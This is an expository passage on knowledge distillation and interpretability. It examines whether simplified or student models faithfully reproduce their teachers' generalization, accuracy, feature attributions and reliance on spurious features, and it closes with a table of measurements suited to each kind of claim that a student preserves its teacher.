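A student can match its teacher on familiar inputs but fail to predict what the teacher will do on new ones. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) tested this by simplifying parts of trained networks. Like distilled students, the simplified networks were approximations that a person could study, though they were not trained separately.

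The first network predicted closing brackets in sequences with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. Its second layer used attention to find the opening bracket that still needed closing. The researchers took the vectors that determined this attention and kept only the few directions along which they varied most over 1,000 training sequences.

With four directions, the simplified network matched the original's predictions on nearly 100% of sequences whose bracket patterns had occurred in training. On new patterns, it often gave different answers, while the original remained almost perfect. On brackets nested more deeply than in training, a simplified version with eight directions failed at depths of 11 and 12, where the original still succeeded. Someone who studied only the simplified network would therefore have underestimated how well the original generalizes.

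Another simplification, in which Friedman and colleagues put all the attention on the single highest-scoring position, led to the opposite mistake. The simplified model closely matched the original on new patterns but was slightly more accurate than it on deeper nesting.

The first failure probably occurred because the directions with the most variation on familiar data may not include everything that matters on new data. The simplified vectors still encoded whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, which was often enough for familiar sequences, but they lost finer distinctions between depths.

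The gap also appeared in networks that predicted the next character of Java code. The simplified networks agreed with the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, but deeper nesting in Java did not reduce agreement. Agreement fell most on names that had already appeared in the same function. Simplifying one attention component that seemed to copy such names reduced agreement on them to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in the other languages. Testing on one kind of new input is therefore not enough, because a simplification may be faithful on that kind and fail on another.

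These networks were small, and the researchers simplified only one component at a time. A short decision tree approximates its teacher much more crudely, so it would be surprising if trees did better, but these experiments didn't measure that.

### The teacher's predictive advantage

A student can also be close to its teacher and still lose whatever made the teacher worth using. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, measures how well the best linear student g reproduces a network f with a linearity score:

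1 − E[(f(x) − g(x))²] / Var(f(x))

The score is 1 if the network's output is a linear function of its inputs and near 0 if a linear student does no better than a constant.

In the main example, a network predicted people's medical insurance costs. Its linearity score was 0.92, so the linear student had high fidelity. The table shows how much of the variance in the true costs each model explained.

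| Model | R² |
|---|---|
| Network | 0.87 |
| Linear model fitted to the true costs | 0.78 |
| Linear student fitted to the network's outputs | 0.67 |

The network outperformed a linear model because it had learned non-linear relationships. A linear student can't represent these, so it failed to match the network.

The student did much worse than the linear model fitted directly, which is harder to explain. If both are the best linear fits on the same data, they differ only by the part of the network's error that is linear in the inputs. That part would have to account for 0.11 of the variance, out of a total error of 0.13. A linear correction would then raise the network's R² from 0.87 to 0.98, which is hardly plausible for insurance costs. Differences between training and test data, or in how Eshbaugh fitted the two linear models, may explain some of the gap. The result shows that high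 fidelity doesn't preserve the teacher's advantage, but the size of the student's deficit needs confirmation.

A second experiment, on Californian house prices, measured fidelity under distribution shift. Eshbaugh trained the models on the middle 80% of the income distribution, then tested them on that range and on the top and bottom 10%.

| Test data | Linearity score | Student's error minus network's error |
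|---|---|---|
| Middle incomes | about 0.65 | +0.199 |
| Lowest incomes | 0.29 | +0.128 |
| Highest incomes | about 0.65 | −0.086 |

The student was equally faithful to the network on middle and high incomes, but it predicted worse than the network on middle incomes and better on high ones. The fidelity scores alone don't show this difference. The low score for the lowest incomes is also ambiguous, because fidelity is calculated by dividing by the variance of the network's outputs. The score can therefore be lower for a group where those outputs vary little, even if the student's errors are no larger there.

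### The same answers for different reasons

Two models can agree on answers without agreeing on which parts of the input matter. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of agreement among eleven language models, including versions of Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini, to find out whether someone could explain a closed model by studying an open one. The study did not distil these models from one another.

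On yes-or-no questions about a short passage, they measured each model's log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of its probabilities for the two answers. They then deleted one sentence of the prompt at a time and recorded the change in log-odds as that sentence's attribution. The table gives the median squared correlation between pairs of models.

| Questions | Log-odds | Attributions |
|---|---|---|
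| All | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| Correct answer is "true" | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Correct answer is "false" | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| "True", and both models right | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| "False", and both models right | 0.20 | 0.51 |

In the first row, the models' answers correlate much more strongly than their reasons, largely because both models can tell "true" from "false". Most of that difference disappears among questions with the same correct answer. In the last two rows, the reasons correlate more strongly than the answers, though selecting questions that both models get right also narrows the range of log-odds, which tends to lower the correlation between the models' log-odds.

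The models do disagree about attributions, though. When Chlenski and colleagues repeated the measurement on the same model, the correlation was at least 0.91, about twice the typical correlation between different models.

Similar internal activity was no better a guide to the models' attributions. The models' average attention to the different sentences was very similar, with a median squared correlation of 0.90, but one model's attention explained only about 0.2% of the variation in another model's attributions.

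An open model could still explain a closed one in favourable cases. In the third of prompts where one sentence strongly supported Qwen 2.5-14B's answer, Qwen identified the passage sentence that most influenced GPT-4o 82% of the time. Choosing a sentence by word overlap succeeded 63% of the time, and choosing at random 29%. In the remaining prompts, Qwen succeeded 47% of the time.

A student trained on a teacher's outputs might match the teacher's attributions better than these independently trained models match each other's, but fidelity alone can't establish this.

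### Rules that also fit a random network

A rule found in a student may look like something the network has learned even if it isn't. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Because the standard analysis tested thousands of places in the brain without correcting for the number of tests, it found activity that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures.

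The paper recommends applying each interpretability method to the same network with random weights as well. If B random networks give scores T_1 to T_B and the trained network scores T, the estimated p-value is

(1 + number of random networks with T_b ≥ T) / (B + 1)

Twenty random networks are enough for a p-value below 0.05, provided that all of them score lower than the trained one.

In one test, a linear classifier predicted whether film reviews were positive or negative from the activations in a single layer of BERT, a language model. For every layer, the classifier was much more accurate than guessing, but not significantly more accurate than with 100 randomly initialised copies of BERT.

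The equivalent control for distillation would be to fit the same kind of tree to random networks. A tree that closely matches a random network still correctly describes that network's outputs. But if trees fit random networks as well as they fit the trained one, high fidelity is not evidence that training produced a simple rule.

The paper also gives an example in which two different explanations fit all the data. A network copies its input x into two internal units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. One explanation mentions only A, and the other mentions only B. They are equally simple, so preferring the simpler one doesn't help. Someone has to set A or B by hand and see how the output changes. Two trees with equal fidelity but different splits pose the same problem, and the way to choose between them is to change the input features.

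### Whether students inherit spurious features

If a teacher relies on a spurious feature, its student may too. This is hard to attribute to the teacher, because a student trained on the same data could have learned to use the feature without a teacher.

Abbasi (2026), in *Unknown-Traffic Detection, Calibration and Shortcut Reliance in Distilled Encrypted-Traffic Classifiers*, separated the effects of distillation and small size by planting a feature in data for recognising web services from encrypted internet traffic. The student network had about 101,000 parameters, and the largest teacher was 112 times its size. Unless the planted feature predicted the label perfectly, small students relied on it about twice as much as the teacher did. Small networks trained without a teacher relied on it just as much as the students, so the likely cause was size rather than distillation.

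In another condition, only the teacher saw the planted feature. Its student could not learn to use the feature but became overconfident like its teacher. Abbasi had fixed ten hypotheses before seeing the test results, and the data supported only two, including this one.

Cheng, Agarwal and Amiri (2025), in *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?*, found a similar pattern with image and language networks. They trained teachers with methods meant to reduce reliance on spurious features, then distilled them into smaller networks. Students generally agreed with their teachers on ordinary test data but often disagreed with them on shifted data, where the students were less accurate. A larger teacher didn't reliably help, and in one case it widened the smallest student's gap between ordinary and shifted performance from 6.5 to 8.1 points.

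Distillation failed to pass on the teacher's robustness, but there is little sign that it made the students worse. Cheng and colleagues conclude that distillation can increase bias, because distilled students had a larger gap between their performance on ordinary and shifted data than students of the same size trained without a teacher. However, the gap grew because distillation improved performance on ordinary data. On shifted text data, distilled and undistilled students differed by at most about a point.

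A student's accuracy on its worst group can depend on its teacher. In *Adaptive Group Robust Ensemble Knowledge Distillation* (2024), students had significantly better worst-group accuracy when their teachers' last layers had been retrained on balanced groups than when their teachers were ordinary. In *Debiased Distillation by Transplanting the Last Layer* (2023), where the student reuses the teacher's last layer, the student's worst group also tended to be the teacher's worst group.

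A student can also learn a spurious feature that the teacher ignores, if that feature predicts the teacher's answers in the distillation data. Suppose the teacher uses only x₁, but x₂ always equals the teacher's answer in those data. A student that uses only x₂ then has perfect fidelity on them but disagrees with the teacher whenever x₂ is reversed. *Investigating the Robustness of Subtask Distillation under Spurious Correlation* (2026) describes this failure in image networks with artificial correlations. Simple distillation methods produced students that did little better than chance on the test data, while a method that aligned the student more closely with the teacher's overall strategy still performed well.

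If a feature such as x₂ is easy to change, one can stop the student from relying on it by randomising it in the distillation inputs and running the teacher on them again. The teacher's outputs stay the same, so x₂ no longer predicts them, and the student has to use x₁.

### Whether reading the student reveals them

Unlike a heat map, a transparent student covers all inputs at once, so the reader can spot a spurious feature without having to choose an image that happens to contain it. If a short tree fitted to the newsgroup classifier splits on the word "Posting", anyone who reads the tree will see it.

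Tan and colleagues' additive students provide some evidence that this works. Their curves showed the steps the researchers had built into one teacher, and also an effect in the credit network that lenders would not expect. Only the credit example resembles a real audit, because the researchers had not built that effect in.

Reading the student can still give a wrong picture of what the teacher uses. If a spurious feature changes the teacher's answer on only 1% of inputs, a student that omits it can have 99% fidelity. If the teacher uses x₂ and the student splits on x₃, which nearly always equals x₂, the reader will wrongly conclude that the teacher uses x₃. In a tree that tests single pixels, a hospital's tag would appear as scattered pixel positions that few people would recognise as a tag.

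The student may also use a feature that the teacher doesn't. In Abbasi's experiments, small students relied on the planted feature more than their teacher did, so an auditor who judged the teacher by inspecting a student would have overestimated the teacher's reliance on that feature. A finding about the student is therefore only a reason to test the teacher.

A stronger test would be to plant spurious features in some teachers but not in others, distil them all, and ask people who don't know what was planted to read the students. How often they found a planted feature, and how often they reported one that wasn't there, would show how well reading a student reveals spurious features. Adebayo and colleagues measured this for heat maps.

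### The case for training a transparent model directly

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Cynthia Rudin argued that people should use interpretable models instead of explaining opaque ones. Applied to distillation, the objection is that a student accurate enough to replace the network could perhaps have been trained directly on the labels, while a less accurate student may explain the network poorly just where an explanation matters.

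The mathematics of squared error supports the first half. Let m(x) be the true average outcome for inputs like x. The expected error of any model g is then

E[(y − g(x))²] = E[(y − m(x))²] + E[(m(x) − g(x))²]

The first term is noise that no model can remove, so with unlimited data, fitting g to the labels gives the best approximation to m that this kind of model allows. Fitting g to a teacher f instead gives the best approximation to f, which can't be more accurate than the fit to the labels and will usually be less accurate if f differs from m.

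Distillation can therefore improve accuracy only by solving a practical problem, such as scarce or noisy labels, a training procedure that misses the best model, or poor features, but these problems are common. Distilled trees have often been a few points more accurate than similar trees trained on labels. Using features chosen partly by attribution, the wavelet student even outperformed its teacher. So one reply to Rudin is that the network may find a representation that direct training would miss.

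A transparent model trained carelessly on hard labels is too weak a comparison to show that distillation helps. In Abbasi's experiments, much of distillation's apparent benefit was available without a teacher. Label smoothing, which makes each label slightly less certain, improved the student's detection of unfamiliar traffic more than distillation did. Before crediting the teacher, researchers should give the directly trained model the same features, the same tuning and softened labels.

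Another reply is that the network itself may be under audit. Rudin's advice is for people who can choose which model to use. A regulator who wants to know how a bank's network treats applicants won't find out by fitting a new model to repayment records. An incomplete student can serve this purpose if it suggests effects that the regulator can then check on the network.

Her objection is much harder to answer when the bank uses a student to explain individual decisions. With 95.5% fidelity, 45 applicants in 1,000 would get an explanation for a decision that the network didn't make. The bank could run both models for each applicant and withhold the explanation whenever they disagree. That would catch those 45, but not the cases where the student reaches the same decision as the network for a different reason.

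### What a claim of preservation should measure

The right measurement depends on what the student is supposed to have preserved.

| Claim | Measurement | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| It gives the teacher's answers | Agreement in each group, including rare ones | A constant answer, and a student of another teacher |
| It does so on new kinds of input | Agreement on several shifted test sets | Agreement on ordinary data |
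| It keeps the teacher's accuracy | Accuracy on true labels | The same kind of model trained directly |
| It relies on the same features | Change in both models' outputs when a feature changes | A separately trained model |
| It shows a rule the network learned | Fidelity of the student | Students fitted to random networks |

Abbasi's design shows how to isolate the teacher's influence. He trained the same student from two teachers, A and B, that were equally accurate but built differently, and also without a teacher. Let r(s, A) be the correlation between the scores of student s and teacher A, where the scores measure how unfamiliar each input looks. If s learned from A and d learned without a teacher, the influence of A is

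[r(s, A) − r(s, B)] − [r(d, A) − r(d, B)]

The subtraction is necessary because every student, even one trained without a teacher, correlated better with one of the two teachers. After this correction, students were measurably closer to their own teacher at a distillation temperature of 4, but not at a temperature of 1, which gave the best accuracy.

A test also needs enough cases from rare groups. If a student agreed with its teacher on all 50 rare inputs in a test, the true rate of disagreement on such inputs could still be almost 6%, at the 95% confidence level. Ruling out a rate above 1% would take about 300 rare inputs with no disagreements.
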